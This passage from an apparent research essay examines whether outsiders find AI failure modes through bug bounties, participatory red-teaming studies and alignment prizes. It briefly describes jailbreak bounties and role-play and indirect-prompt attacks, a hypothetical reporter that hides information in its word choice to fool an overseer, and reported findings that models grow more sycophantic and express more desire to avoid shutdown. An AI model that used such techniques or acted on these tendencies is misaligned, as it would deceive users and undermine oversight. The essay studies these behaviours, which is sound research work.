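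Google's dedicated AI bounty, launched in October 2025, is even narrower. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excluded jailbreaks, alignment issues and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Under those rules, an outsider who discovered that a Google model deceives its users could not have claimed a reward.

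The bounties for biological risk are the most selective. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required applicants to give their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) drew participants partly from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and partly from new applications. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and everyone accepted signs a non-disclosure agreement.

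These rules do let in people from one other field, biosecurity. New applicants for the GPT-5.5 round needed experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity, according to Cyber Security News (2026). A biosecurity specialist might never have worked on AI but knows which answers would help someone build a weapon, and is therefore a solution neighbour for this kind of failure. A linguist or a schoolteacher would find it much harder to qualify, even if they were good at getting round a model's refusals.

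The companies also tend to bring back the same people. Anthropic started its May 2025 bounty with participants from the previous year's, then moved them on to another programme for its next model. OpenAI did not require people who had applied for the GPT-5.5 round to reapply for the permanent one. Maillart and colleagues recommend something close to the opposite. Reusing hunters may be less of a problem than in ordinary software, because each new model gives them something new to attack. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing hunters' attention to major updates for this reason, but a new model doesn't change how returning hunters think.

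### The case for vetting

Bounty programmes have good reasons to be selective about who takes part. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous, and a contestant who found one could publish or sell it. Anthropic accounts for this risk in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, which it published in 2026 along with a HackerOne programme for reporting them. The scale can rate the same jailbreak as less severe when a vetted person finds it, because one of its four scores measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. That score is zero if a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak confidential, and the maximum if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public.

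An open contest can also teach would-be attackers. In the 2025 public round, players learned from the automatic grader whether they had extracted enough detail. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to find this out by following the instructions, which is far slower and harder. Turning someone away from a bounty denies them this feedback and early access to unreleased systems, though they can still attack models that are already released.

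Anthropic gave a more practical reason for its invitations. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company wrote that it restricted entry so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. Triage has become a bigger problem since then. In *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, Garland (2026) describes the trouble that a large number of machine-written reports caused for Google's program.

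Maillart and colleagues warn that vetting participants is expensive and shrinks the pool of hunters. Anthropic's scale also gives a reason to include some beginners. An expert who spends a month on a jailbreak can show that it exists, but not how likely an ordinary user would be to stumble on it. If a beginner finds the same jailbreak in an afternoon, it is easier to discover, and therefore more serious, than the expert's report alone would suggest.

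A dangerous subject doesn't always require a closed contest. Anthropic ran its public round on chemical weapons, one of the most sensitive subjects, and for the invited round it chose test questions that it considered safe to share. The safety argument for closed contests is even weaker for failures such as bad tax advice or flattery. A report that a chatbot flatters users gives an attacker very little. Experts from distant fields might help most with failures like these, but current bounties are least likely to pay for them.

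### What selection does to the evidence

Suppose 400 people from AI and security and 400 from distant fields apply to a bounty. The organiser admits applicants who can show skill at jailbreaking, which 80% of the AI and security applicants and 20% of the others can do. That leaves 320 people from AI and security and 80 from distant fields.

If the 80 outsiders then did as well as the 320 specialists, that would not show that outsiders in general are as good as specialists, because the 80 got in by already having the specialists' main skill. The organiser would learn nothing about the 320 people from distant fields it turned away, some of whom might have found failures that no jailbreaker would look for. If the 80 did better, the reason might be the unusual talent or persistence it takes to teach oneself a difficult skill outside one's profession. InnoCentive's solvers also selected themselves,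 but they were not screened for skill in the field the problem came from.

A bounty that recruits practised attackers can still show that people outside a company find flaws its staff missed. Being outside the company was enough to expose the mistake in how Anthropic had deployed its filters. To learn whether coming from a distant field also matters, the organiser would at least have to record applicants' fields and report results for each one. Outsiders probably couldn't assemble that record themselves for OpenAI's bounties, because its non-disclosure agreements cover every prompt, reply and finding.

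## Do people with other expertise find failures that AI specialists overlook?

People who know a harm well can recognise bad answers that others would accept, and they can name kinds of failure that a test has left out. The evidence comes from small studies of clinicians, clergy, language experts and people who face a particular stereotype. None of these studies appears to have included a separate group of AI specialists doing the same task, so we can't tell whether specialists would have overlooked the same failures. The researchers also chose most of the testers for their knowledge of the harm, so the testers' success is a reason to invite people with relevant knowledge, but little evidence of whether distance from AI helps.

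### Recognising a bad answer

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at Stanford where 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical people tried to make ChatGPT fail at medical work. They wrote 376 prompts of the kind a doctor might use, such as requests to summarise a patient's notes or suggest a treatment. The researchers ran each prompt on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023, and later on GPT-4o. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate, meaning they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or mishandled private information. The participants were looking for weaknesses, so a doctor would probably have seen a lower rate in normal use.

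Many of the errors would be hard to spot without medical training. In one, the model ruled out a STEMI, a type of heart attack, in a woman with chest pain because her heart trace lacked the usual sign. A reviewer pointed out that this sign can take up to 12 hours to appear. In another, a patient's notes mentioned "SCDs", which are devices that help prevent blood clots, but the model wrote that the patient was getting nothing to prevent them. The six reviewers were medical students, so catching these errors took some medical knowledge but not a senior specialist's expertise.

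*STAR* tests recognition more directly, although it compares members of a group with non-members, not outsiders with AI specialists. In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind paid 225 people in the United States to attack a chatbot and 286 to judge the resulting conversations, with many people doing both. Software wrote each attacker's instructions, which named the rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Attackers spent about 1,600 hours producing 8,360 conversations, and judges spent about another 1,600 hours assessing them. Members of the targeted group judged most of the hate speech and stereotype conversations, but the researchers gave some to non-members for comparison.

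| Outcome | Members of the group | Non-members | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Judge says the chatbot broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacker makes the chatbot break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacker makes the chatbot break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Members were more likely to say that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule. Across both rules, they objected more often when the chatbot only alluded to their group or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Non-members seemed more willing to excuse a conversation if the chatbot had added a disclaimer.

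The size of the overall difference is unclear. The text of *STAR* gives combined rates of 45% for members and 30% for non-members, but its table gives 45% and 39%. Even 39% looks too low, because non-members' separate rates for hate speech and stereotypes were both 41%. The true gap is probably closer to 5 percentage points than to 15.

A higher rate doesn't prove that members were more accurate, since they may have been stricter. The researchers prioritize members' judgements because members are the people the chatbot's words would hurt. That is a reasonable way to decide whose opinion should count, but it doesn't show that the non-members made mistakes.

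### Making the failure happen

Knowing a stereotype well might also help someone get a chatbot to repeat it. In *STAR*, members of the targeted group made about half of the attacks, and they were no better than non-members at getting the chatbot to break the assigned rule. But the non-members' instructions named the group and the rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have thought of those attacks themselves. The researchers also warn that detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise.

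In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave their testers more freedom. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group commonly stereotyped as inferior to people from the capital's prestigious universities. After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice. Together, the participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

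The participants drew heavily on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked the model to imagine a parent interviewing a tutor from a regional university and then gossiping about the tutor to a friend. Another argued that people who haven't experienced a stereotype "can't ask deeper questions". That may be true, but Kim and colleagues had no comparison group to test it.

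The participants also graded their own attacks. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. They may have been better attackers or quicker to call a response harmful. Participants asked the model to play a prejudiced character in 37 attempts, and 26 of these worked. Role-play is a familiar method, and the researchers had supplied a template for it.

Some responses advised participants to overcome discrimination through their own efforts. Participants consistently judged these harmful because the advice treated the discrimination as a fact of life. Someone who had never faced the stereotype could easily have found the same advice sympathetic. If so, the participants' experience helped them mainly to recognise the harm, as in *STAR*.

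The participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the session, they became more conscious of stigma, and their esteem for their group fell. Their individual self-esteem did not change measurably. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that Kim and colleagues recommended follow-up support, even after screening out applicants who showed signs of trauma. One participant said that when the AI spoke, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Yet 14 said the session was too short and were disappointed to stop. The researchers did not follow the participants over time, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

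Kim and colleagues also write that medical professionals on red teams have found "critical clinical risks overlooked by technical teams". The Stanford workshop can't support this claim, because every table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. Chang and colleagues observed that the clinicians supplied difficult medical situations while the technical participants suggested ways of prompting the model.

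That combination worked well. For example, when asked directly whether doctors should adjust an estimate of kidney function for a patient's race, the model was likely to warn that this practice is outdated, but it usually gave no warning when asked to calculate the estimate with the biased equation. Asking indirectly is an old trick, but using it here required knowing that the equation existed.

In another case, a doctor planned to leave a letter in the lobby of a man's workplace telling him that he had brain cancer, and the model drafted it. When asked directly whether it was appropriate to leave private health information in a public place, the models answered no. The letter may show a new failure mode, in which a model helps a well-meaning professional breach a patient's confidentiality. But there is no record of what OpenAI already knew, so it is impossible to tell whether insiders had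 missed it.

### Deciding what to test

The Singapore challenge is the clearest example of testers adding to the list of failures. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 people from nine Asian countries spent half a day in November 2024 looking for cultural bias in four language models. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, had mainly sought experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. The participants tested the models in English and in a language of their own country, posing as ordinary users rather than attackers. They flagged 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. A later online event with 308 people from seven countries added another 1,887.

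About two weeks before the challenge, the 54 participants met online to decide which biases mattered most in their countries. They started from a list that IMDA had adapted from a widely used American test. The Indian participants added caste and ranked it as their top concern. The Vietnamese participants explained that age prejudice in their country is often directed at young people. The South Korean participants brought up prejudice about physical appearance, which IMDA describes as unique to South Korea, although the American test already included it.

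Local knowledge also helped participants recognise failures. One tester asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester flagged this as repeating racial stereotypes about vice. A reader who didn't know Singapore would probably have seen nothing wrong.

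The challenge's figures are less useful than its examples. Annotators accepted 67% of the flagged responses in regional languages and 49% of those in English. The models' safeguards may have been weaker outside English, but many participants may also have been more fluent in their regional language, and different people graded the two sets. Some prompts forced a model to choose between two groups, for example by asking which was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspects the model may sometimes have picked whichever group came first.

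Some of the participants had ties to AI. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six participants came from organisations that included a national research centre for language models, the country's AI safety institute and its deep learning association. IMDA doesn't compare these participants' results with those of the linguists and sociologists.

Some people in AI had already considered caste. *STAR*, which Google DeepMind published several months before the challenge, suggests replacing "race" with "caste" when adapting its instructions to other places. The Indian participants had found a gap in one list, and IMDA doesn't report what the developers of the four models already knew. Finding such a gap is still valuable, because a developer who relied on the American test would not have measured caste bias.

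The next edition left less room for additions of this kind because the organisers chose in advance which failure participants should cause. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries played capture the flag, trying to make apps leak protected data. Language skills still helped. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data from an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. The participant had found a faster way to cause the chosen failure, not a new failure mode.

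Religious leaders may identify a different kind of harm. For *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) held a workshop in which 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders tested ChatGPT-5. The leaders came from the Seattle area and met at Microsoft Research, according to the organisation AI and Faith. Lutz and Weyl argue that developers who consult only mental health professionals leave out clergy and others whom much of the world turns to in a crisis.

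The faith leaders described harms to communities as well as to individuals. In an invented example, a chatbot might comfort a grieving woman so well that she stops going to her congregation, which then loses someone who used to comfort others. She might be happy with every conversation, so grading each one separately would not reveal the harm. Including harms to communities would be a new description of what counts as failure, the largest of the four grades of finding. But 11 leaders from three related religions are a narrow sample, and identifying a possible harm doesn't show that chatbots cause it. Lutz and Weyl ran a computational audit alongside the workshop, but it can't show what a team of AI specialists would have noticed.

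Effoduh, a law professor who joined a red-teaming exercise in 2023, makes a similar argument for lawyers in *Fit for Deployment?*. When the model made false claims about a living person, he thought of defamation, and when it revealed what looked like training data, he thought of data protection law. He argues that without a lawyer, the team might have recorded both just as "problematic outputs". He doesn't compare teams with and without lawyers, and his examples don't suggest that anyone needed legal training to produce these outputs. But a lawyer could help a company decide what to fix first by identifying which outputs might lead to a lawsuit.

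### Could specialists work from a checklist?

AI specialists might reply that they need only a good list of things to test, not clergy or sociologists on the team. *STAR* partly supports this, since non-members were just as good at causing the assigned failure once the instructions specified what to look for. Chang and colleagues also reused the workshop's 376 prompts on GPT-4o in 2024, without bringing the participants back. IMDA planned for reuse from the start, giving more points for exposing bias with a single prompt because such prompts are easier to turn into a standard test.

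A checklist is especially useful for repeated testing. At Stanford, 81 prompts got an appropriate answer from GPT-3.5 but an inappropriate one from at least one newer model. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But a developer can rerun hundreds of prompts with every update much more easily than they can bring back a room full of doctors.

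But somebody must first write each item. Kennedy and colleagues repeat the criticism that in-house red teams favour categories of harm chosen by developers over those that users might describe. A specialist can quickly look up caste, but only after realising that it belongs on the list. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) comes from a consortium with members at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. Its members contribute questions and grading rules based on their knowledge of particular faiths, and shared software can test models on all of the questions in the same way.

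Grading the answers also takes expertise. A grader who didn't know the stereotypes would pass the dialogue between the three prisoners. IMDA found annotation the hardest part of its project, largely because it needed people who knew each language and culture well. Chang and colleagues already had the prompts when they tested GPT-4o, but they still needed medically trained reviewers to grade its answers.

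So relevant experts seem most useful for writing the list and grading the answers, and less useful for the many hours of attacking in between. They also become less useful as the list improves. Once caste is on it, insiders are much more likely to find caste-related failures themselves, so the next person who knows about caste finds fewer new ones.

### Close to the harm, or just far from AI?

Most of these testers were solution neighbours. A cardiologist can recognise a heart attack because of her medical training, and her ignorance of AI probably doesn't help. An AI researcher with a medical degree might do even better. We can't tell from the Stanford workshop, because its clinicians and computer scientists wrote prompts together.

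To separate the two kinds of distance, researchers would need to compare four groups: people who know both AI and the harm, only AI, only the harm, or neither. *STAR* comes nearest to isolating the effect of closeness to the harm, because it compares people who differ mainly in whether they belong to the targeted group. It found that members of that group had a clear advantage only in judging hate speech. Relevance is therefore a more plausible explanation than distance, but the evidence for it is also thin. In NASA's contests, solution neighbours won no more often than strangers.

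Neither these studies nor the public events and bounties document a case of someone far removed from both AI and the harm finding a new failure mode. This is only weak evidence that such people can't find one, because organisers who invite experts choose those whose expertise seems relevant, and organisers who invite the public rarely record participants' occupations.

One anecdote seems at first to describe outsiders finding a failure that AI specialists missed. The GDELT Project's *GenAI, Disinformation & The Critical Importance Of Applied Real World LLM Red Teaming* describes a test of a leading model that analyses images. GDELT, which monitors the world's news, found that how well the model identified deepfakes depended on the politician or topic in the picture. The model labelled real pictures of some politicians fake and fake pictures of others real, and its answers described running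 detection software that it hadn't used. The company was surprised, because a large group of academics and other experts had tested this scenario and concluded that the failure could never happen. None of them had checked whether the answer changed with the politician. GDELT says it found the flaw in less than a minute.

If the account is accurate, the company's testers clearly missed this failure. But GDELT doesn't name the company or the model, and it tells the story to argue that companies should rely more on people like its own staff. Its staff were heavy users of AI, working from a prepared set of tests on a subject they knew well. They were outside the company and the trust and safety profession, but close to both AI and the harm. A checklist with an instruction to repeat each question for several politicians could also have caught the flaw.

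Ordinary users may be a better source of discoveries by people without special expertise. *STAR* compared conversations from three red-teaming exercises with conversations that users had flagged for undesirable chatbot behaviour, and sorted them all into 20 groups by similarity. About 30% of the user-flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3% of *STAR*'s own conversations and about 0.5% or less of those from Anthropic's red teaming and DEF CON 2023. Users were finding problems in an area that red teamers had hardly explored.

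This doesn't show that the users found new failure modes, because many may have been complaining about familiar problems, such as invented facts. The researchers also warn that differences in writing style may have affected the sorting. It is unclear, too, whether these users were far removed from the harm. A tenant who knows nothing about housing law, for example, can still be harmed by bad advice about her lease.

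If anyone who notices a harm counts as close to it, no result could show that closeness doesn't matter. To test whether it matters, researchers would have to decide who counts as close before the testing starts, using facts such as a person's job, language or experience of the harm. They could then see whether anyone outside that group found something new.

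## Have outsiders won open prizes for alignment research?

There is little evidence that people from distant fields win alignment prizes. Where organisers published winners' affiliations, most winners already worked on AI or its risks. Organisers of the later contests mostly published names without backgrounds. Only the Inverse Scaling Prize directly rewarded finding failure modes, and its entrants found 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. The trend later reversed on many of these tasks when even larger models were tested.

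### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, three organisers offered $5,000 for ideas on how to make AI do what people intend. Entrants could submit blog posts as well as papers. *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports that the organisers received more than 40 entries and tripled the prize money.

Scott Garrabrant won first prize for a taxonomy of what goes wrong when someone optimises a measure of a goal instead of the goal itself. For example, a school might focus on test scores and neglect what the tests leave out. Of the winning entries, his taxonomy came closest to a list of failure modes. Garrabrant was an insider who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment.

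Three more rounds followed in 2018, but interest fell. The second drew 37 entries, the third 12 participants and the fourth 10 entries. Over the four rounds the organisers made 17 awards totalling $60,000. (The summary on the forum LessWrong, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives a total of $50,000, but its figures for the individual rounds add up to $60,000.) Eight of the 17 awards went to Garrabrant, his MIRI colleague Vanessa Kosoy and a student named Alexander Turner, though Garrabrant shared one of his.

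Ten people won prizes in the first two rounds. Seven belonged to universities, nonprofits or companies working on AI, including two at the Australian National University, one of whom was also at DeepMind (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). The organisers listed the other three as "unaffiliated", which doesn't reveal their fields. One of them, Alex Mennen, seems to have been fairly close to the subject, since he recalled having one of his winning ideas at the 2017 AI Summer Fellows programme.

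Of the winners, Turner came closest to being an outsider from a distant field. He won $2,500 in the third round for work on preventing AI systems from causing unwanted side effects, according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), one reader wrote that no winner seemed to have had a full-time project outside alignment. Turner replied that he had been taking courses and doing research on computational molecule design. He said he had worked on the winning idea for perhaps five to ten hours a week, and that its core had come to him within an hour of starting to think about a well-known list of AI safety problems.

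But Turner was already entering the field. He had first developed the idea for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research centre in Berkeley. When he won again in the fourth round, CHAI (2019) described him as a former intern.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, ran a contest on the narrower question of how developers can train a model to give answers that reflect the information it has learned.

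ARC's example is a diamond in a room with a camera. One AI predicts what the camera will show, and a second program, the "reporter", reads the first AI's internal state and answers questions about the room. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the lens. The predictor's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. An honest reporter would report this, while a bad one would say whatever a person watching the video would believe, in this case that the diamond is safe. If people train the reporter by rewarding answers that look right to them, both kinds can score equally well.

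ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training method that would favour the honest reporter. ARC had already listed situations in which earlier methods would fail. A proposal could win if it worked in all of them, so that ARC needed a new counterexample to show how it could fail. The $50,000 prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that was either very promising or required a new idea to defeat.

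The contest drew 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC found some tricks and counterexamples that were new to it, but most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. The submissions also resembled one another more than ARC had expected.

The most common winning approach was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI with a task, on the theory that true answers are useful. ARC pointed out that a reporter could give false answers and hide useful information in its choice of words. Entrants who had not tried to prevent this got at most an honourable mention. Those who did prevent it, for example by limiting the possible answers, forced ARC to find a subtler way of hiding information, and won prizes.

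The contest produced few new ideas for so many entrants. But entrants had to study ARC's report and work through its counterexamples, which taught them to think as ARC did. Their ideas were probably more alike than they would have been if ARC had left the question open.

The contest sought new ideas, but Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* says it existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. Entries that duplicated ARC's ideas were useful for that purpose, because someone who independently reinvents those ideas in a few weeks has shown that they can do the work. Jacob Hilton, who is listed in the 2022 results, now helps run ARC's contests, but the published results don't show whether the prize contributed to his getting that role.

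ARC published winners' names but not their jobs or fields. At least two of the people it named, Abram Demski and John Maxwell, had also won the AI Alignment Prize. One award-winner commented under *Prizes for ELK proposals* on LessWrong that they had been on the forum for about a month. This person was new to the community, but could have worked in machine learning or in an unrelated field.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

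Language models usually improve at a task as developers make them larger and train them for longer. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize asked entrants to find important exceptions, meaning tasks on which larger models do worse. Such a task could mean that training teaches a bad behaviour, and the problem might then grow as models became more powerful. Entrants could decide which failure modes to look for, unlike in a capture the flag event.

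NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a $100,000 grand prize and another $150,000 in smaller prizes. The contest ran from June to October 2022. Each entrant submitted a dataset of test questions with correct answers. The organisers ran each dataset on models of different sizes, including several series they had held back from entrants, and paid crowdworkers to check that people could do the tasks. The models' scores would show whether larger ones did worse, so entrants didn't have to persuade the judges of a theory.

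The first round of the Inverse Scaling Prize drew 43 submissions and awarded four prizes, according to the organisers' announcement. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the results, reports 99 submissions and 11 winners in total. All 11 won a Third Prize, the lowest of three tiers, so at least $100,000 of the prize money went unspent.

One winning task tested a basic rule of logic called *modus tollens*. For example, if the shop is always closed on holidays and it is open today, then today is not a holiday. Larger models were more likely to misjudge whether a conclusion of this kind was valid. According to a discussion under *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, the entrants argued that this mattered because larger models were making a logical mistake that people tend to make.

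Another winning task redefined a familiar mathematical symbol. For example, a prompt might say that π stands for 462 and then ask for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that has seen the usual value of π many times may answer 3.

The paper traces the failures to four likely causes:

- Larger models sometimes repeat text they have memorised instead of following the instructions in front of them.
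- They imitate undesirable patterns in their training data.
- They solve an easier task that resembles the real one.
- They draw the wrong lesson from worked examples that are correct but misleading.

These count as failure modes, which most red-teaming contests have not produced. It is less clear that insiders had missed them, because the paper also cites examples from earlier research to support the same four causes, and nobody published a list of what AI companies already knew.

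The organisers explained in *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* that they gave no grand prize because they hadn't found "robust, major long-term-relevant problems". Most of the winning tasks showed models making mistakes, such as misapplying an unusual definition of π. Such mistakes make a model unreliable, but they don't mean it is pursuing something its developers don't want.

Many of the mistakes were also temporary. Google researchers tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. On six tasks, performance got worse as models grew and then recovered at the largest sizes. It kept getting worse on four and improved on one. An early version of this test was open to dispute because the researchers had changed some prompts, sometimes by adding a worked example, which gives the model a large hint. But in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4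 also reversed the trend on a winning task about judging whether a bet had been wise.

The 2022 models did fail in these ways, and a company selling one would have wanted to know. But the failures were a poor guide to how later models would behave. *Inverse Scaling* itself concludes that trends across smaller models predict the behaviour of larger ones less reliably than researchers had thought.

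The contest provides little evidence about how well people from distant fields do. The organisers advertised it through the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose members study how computers process language, and entrants had to build a dataset that met technical rules. Both would have favoured people already familiar with language models. *Inverse Scaling* credits the winners as co-authors, but its author list doesn't give their fields.

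### Goal misgeneralisation and shutdown

The Alignment Awards of 2022 and 2023 offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems, and *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* invited anyone to enter. The first, *goal misgeneralisation*, happens when an AI learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong elsewhere. For example, if the coin in a video game is always at the right end during training, an AI may learn to run right instead of to get the coin. The second was part of *corrigibility*, the problem of making AI systems accept correction. Entrants had to suggest how to build a capable agent that shuts down when told to and doesn't try to prevent or cause the order.

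*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions and seven main prizes totalling $61,000. The organisers published the winners' names and abstracts with the judges' comments, but not the winners' backgrounds.

The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley. Standard decision theory assumes that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposed dropping this assumption for outcomes in which someone presses the shutdown button at different times. An agent with no preference between those outcomes would have no reason to give anything up to hasten or delay the press. Philosophers and economists developed much of the theory he used, so ideas from outside machine learning can win such a contest. But people who win with these ideas aren't necessarily new to alignment, and Thornley's entry builds on an earlier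 alignment paper about the same problem.

The entry that revealed the most about failure modes came from well inside the field. Ethan Perez, an organiser of the Inverse Scaling Prize, and three colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them. This is sycophancy, which OpenAI failed to catch in GPT-4o about two years later. More training on human feedback also made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

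This was close to what the Inverse Scaling Prize's organizers had hoped to pay $100,000 for. The models seemed to have learned the tendencies in training, and the tendencies seemed likely to matter in more capable models. Perez's team won $6,000, but Perez took no share because he had advised the contest. This discovery, made by insiders, may be the best from any of the four contests, judged by how much the failure mattered later.

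### Who can recognise a good answer?

Broadcast search works best when the seeker can check a solution against a stated criterion, as InnoCentive's clients could. A chemist who needs a compound that survives boiling can test a proposed one by boiling it, whether or not the proposer uses the chemist's vocabulary. Many alignment questions have no such test. Nobody can yet check a plan for controlling a superhuman AI by trying it on one, so judges have to read the plan and decide whether it makes sense.

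The contests varied a great deal in this respect. The table also includes a challenge that ARC launched in 2026.

| Contest | What people submitted | How organisers chose winners | Largest prize offered | Largest prize paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge | A program | Mostly by its score on hidden tests | $50,000 | Undecided when entries closed |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | A dataset | Whether larger models did worse, then how much it mattered | $100,000 | A Third Prize |
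| Eliciting latent knowledge | A training method | Whether ARC needed a new counterexample | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Alignment Awards | A paper or essay | Judges' opinions | Up to $100,000 | $16,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize | A paper or blog posts | Organisers' opinions | At least $5,000 | $7,500 |

Paul de Font-Reaulx's entry, which won $5,000 in the Alignment Awards, shows why unfamiliar language is a problem. He argued that people can predict one another's preferences because values have a hierarchy, in which someone wants one thing because it leads to another, and that an AI could learn to use this structure. The judge John Wentworth restated the main idea, "translated to standard technical language," and called it interesting and new to him, though he thought the paper did little to develop it technically.

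The translation worked in this case, but the organisers described only the seven winners, so readers can't tell whether a judge misunderstood another entry or gave up on it. Translation also makes it harder to tell whether an idea is new. A reader of the results suggested that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham had already done some work on the structure that Wentworth found novel.

Judges can still reward an argument from another field when they know that field well enough to follow it. An essay that argued from economics won one of the $50,000 first prizes in the AI Worldviews Contest, which covered the risks and timing of advanced AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the essay argued that investors don't expect such AI within 30 years.

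ARC's contest on latent knowledge tried to avoid the problem by turning a conceptual question into a game with rules. This made judging more consistent than a vote on the best essay would have been, but not objective. ARC said it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records that eight of 25 people won a prize in the first half.

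A dataset is easier to check because anyone can run the *modus tollens* questions on a set of models and see whether the scores fall. Deciding whether the fall matters still requires human judgement. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize found 11 entries that passed the measurable test, but considered none important enough for the grand prize.

Reports of AI failures are more like these datasets than like essays on shutdown, because other people can repeat the prompts and see what the model does. An outsider who finds a failure can prove that it happens without knowing the right vocabulary, though they may still need a judge who understands why it matters. So outsiders' weak record in conceptual contests is not strong evidence that they would do badly at finding failures.

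### A contest with a score

In 2026 ARC and the contest website AIcrowd set a problem whose entries could be scored exactly. A capable AI might behave well in every test, so ARC wants to predict rare, dangerous behaviour by examining the AI's internals. As a first step, entrants write a program that estimates the average output of a small neural network with random settings. Each program gets a fixed amount of computation, and the one with the smallest error wins.

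AIcrowd allows any method and encourages entrants to use AI. The first phase offered $50,000 and the second, which closed to entries in October, offered $100,000.

The first phase attracted 311 entrants. One of them, a security engineer who writes as jamesrahenry, finished 133rd on the public ranking. In *Predicting a network without running*, he reports that the organisers removed two leading entries with implausibly good scores. Some entrants had also used hundreds of submissions to tune their programs to the 50 public test networks, which turned out to be unusually easy. The final ranking uses networks that entrants haven't seen.

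Even honest entrants could score well without giving ARC what it wanted. ARC was hoping for better ways to calculate the answer from the network's internals, but the best methods in the first phase mostly ran the network on well-chosen inputs and averaged the results. The organisers changed the shape of the networks for the second phase to give methods that use the internals a better chance, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Although the contest has an exact score, ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* also describe separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, which ARC awards at its own discretion for the method that most improves its understanding.

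A clear score lets outsiders compete on equal terms, but it also lets AI compete. Nearly all the later write-ups that jamesrahenry read reported that AI agents had run most of the experiments, and one 82-page report came from someone who had never opened a code editor. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI systems to work on fixing alignment failures in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure. Outsiders may keep an advantage for longer on problems that nobody yet knows how to score.

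### Prizes, grants and training

The best argument for prizes is that they reach many people cheaply. The AI Alignment Prize paid out about $600 per entry received, and the contest on latent knowledge about $1,400. Organisers don't have to decide in advance who is qualified, and entrants don't need a degree or a reference. One LessWrong reader said the AI Alignment Prize had prompted them to put real effort into alignment because they took it as a sign that serious researchers wanted input from "random amateur" readers.

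Prizes can also get established researchers to finish work. Garrabrant's winning taxonomy had been in his drafts for months, about a fifth of it written. Kosoy thought she would probably not have written her winning research agenda without the prize, or would have written it much later. These effects are useful, but both researchers were already in the field.

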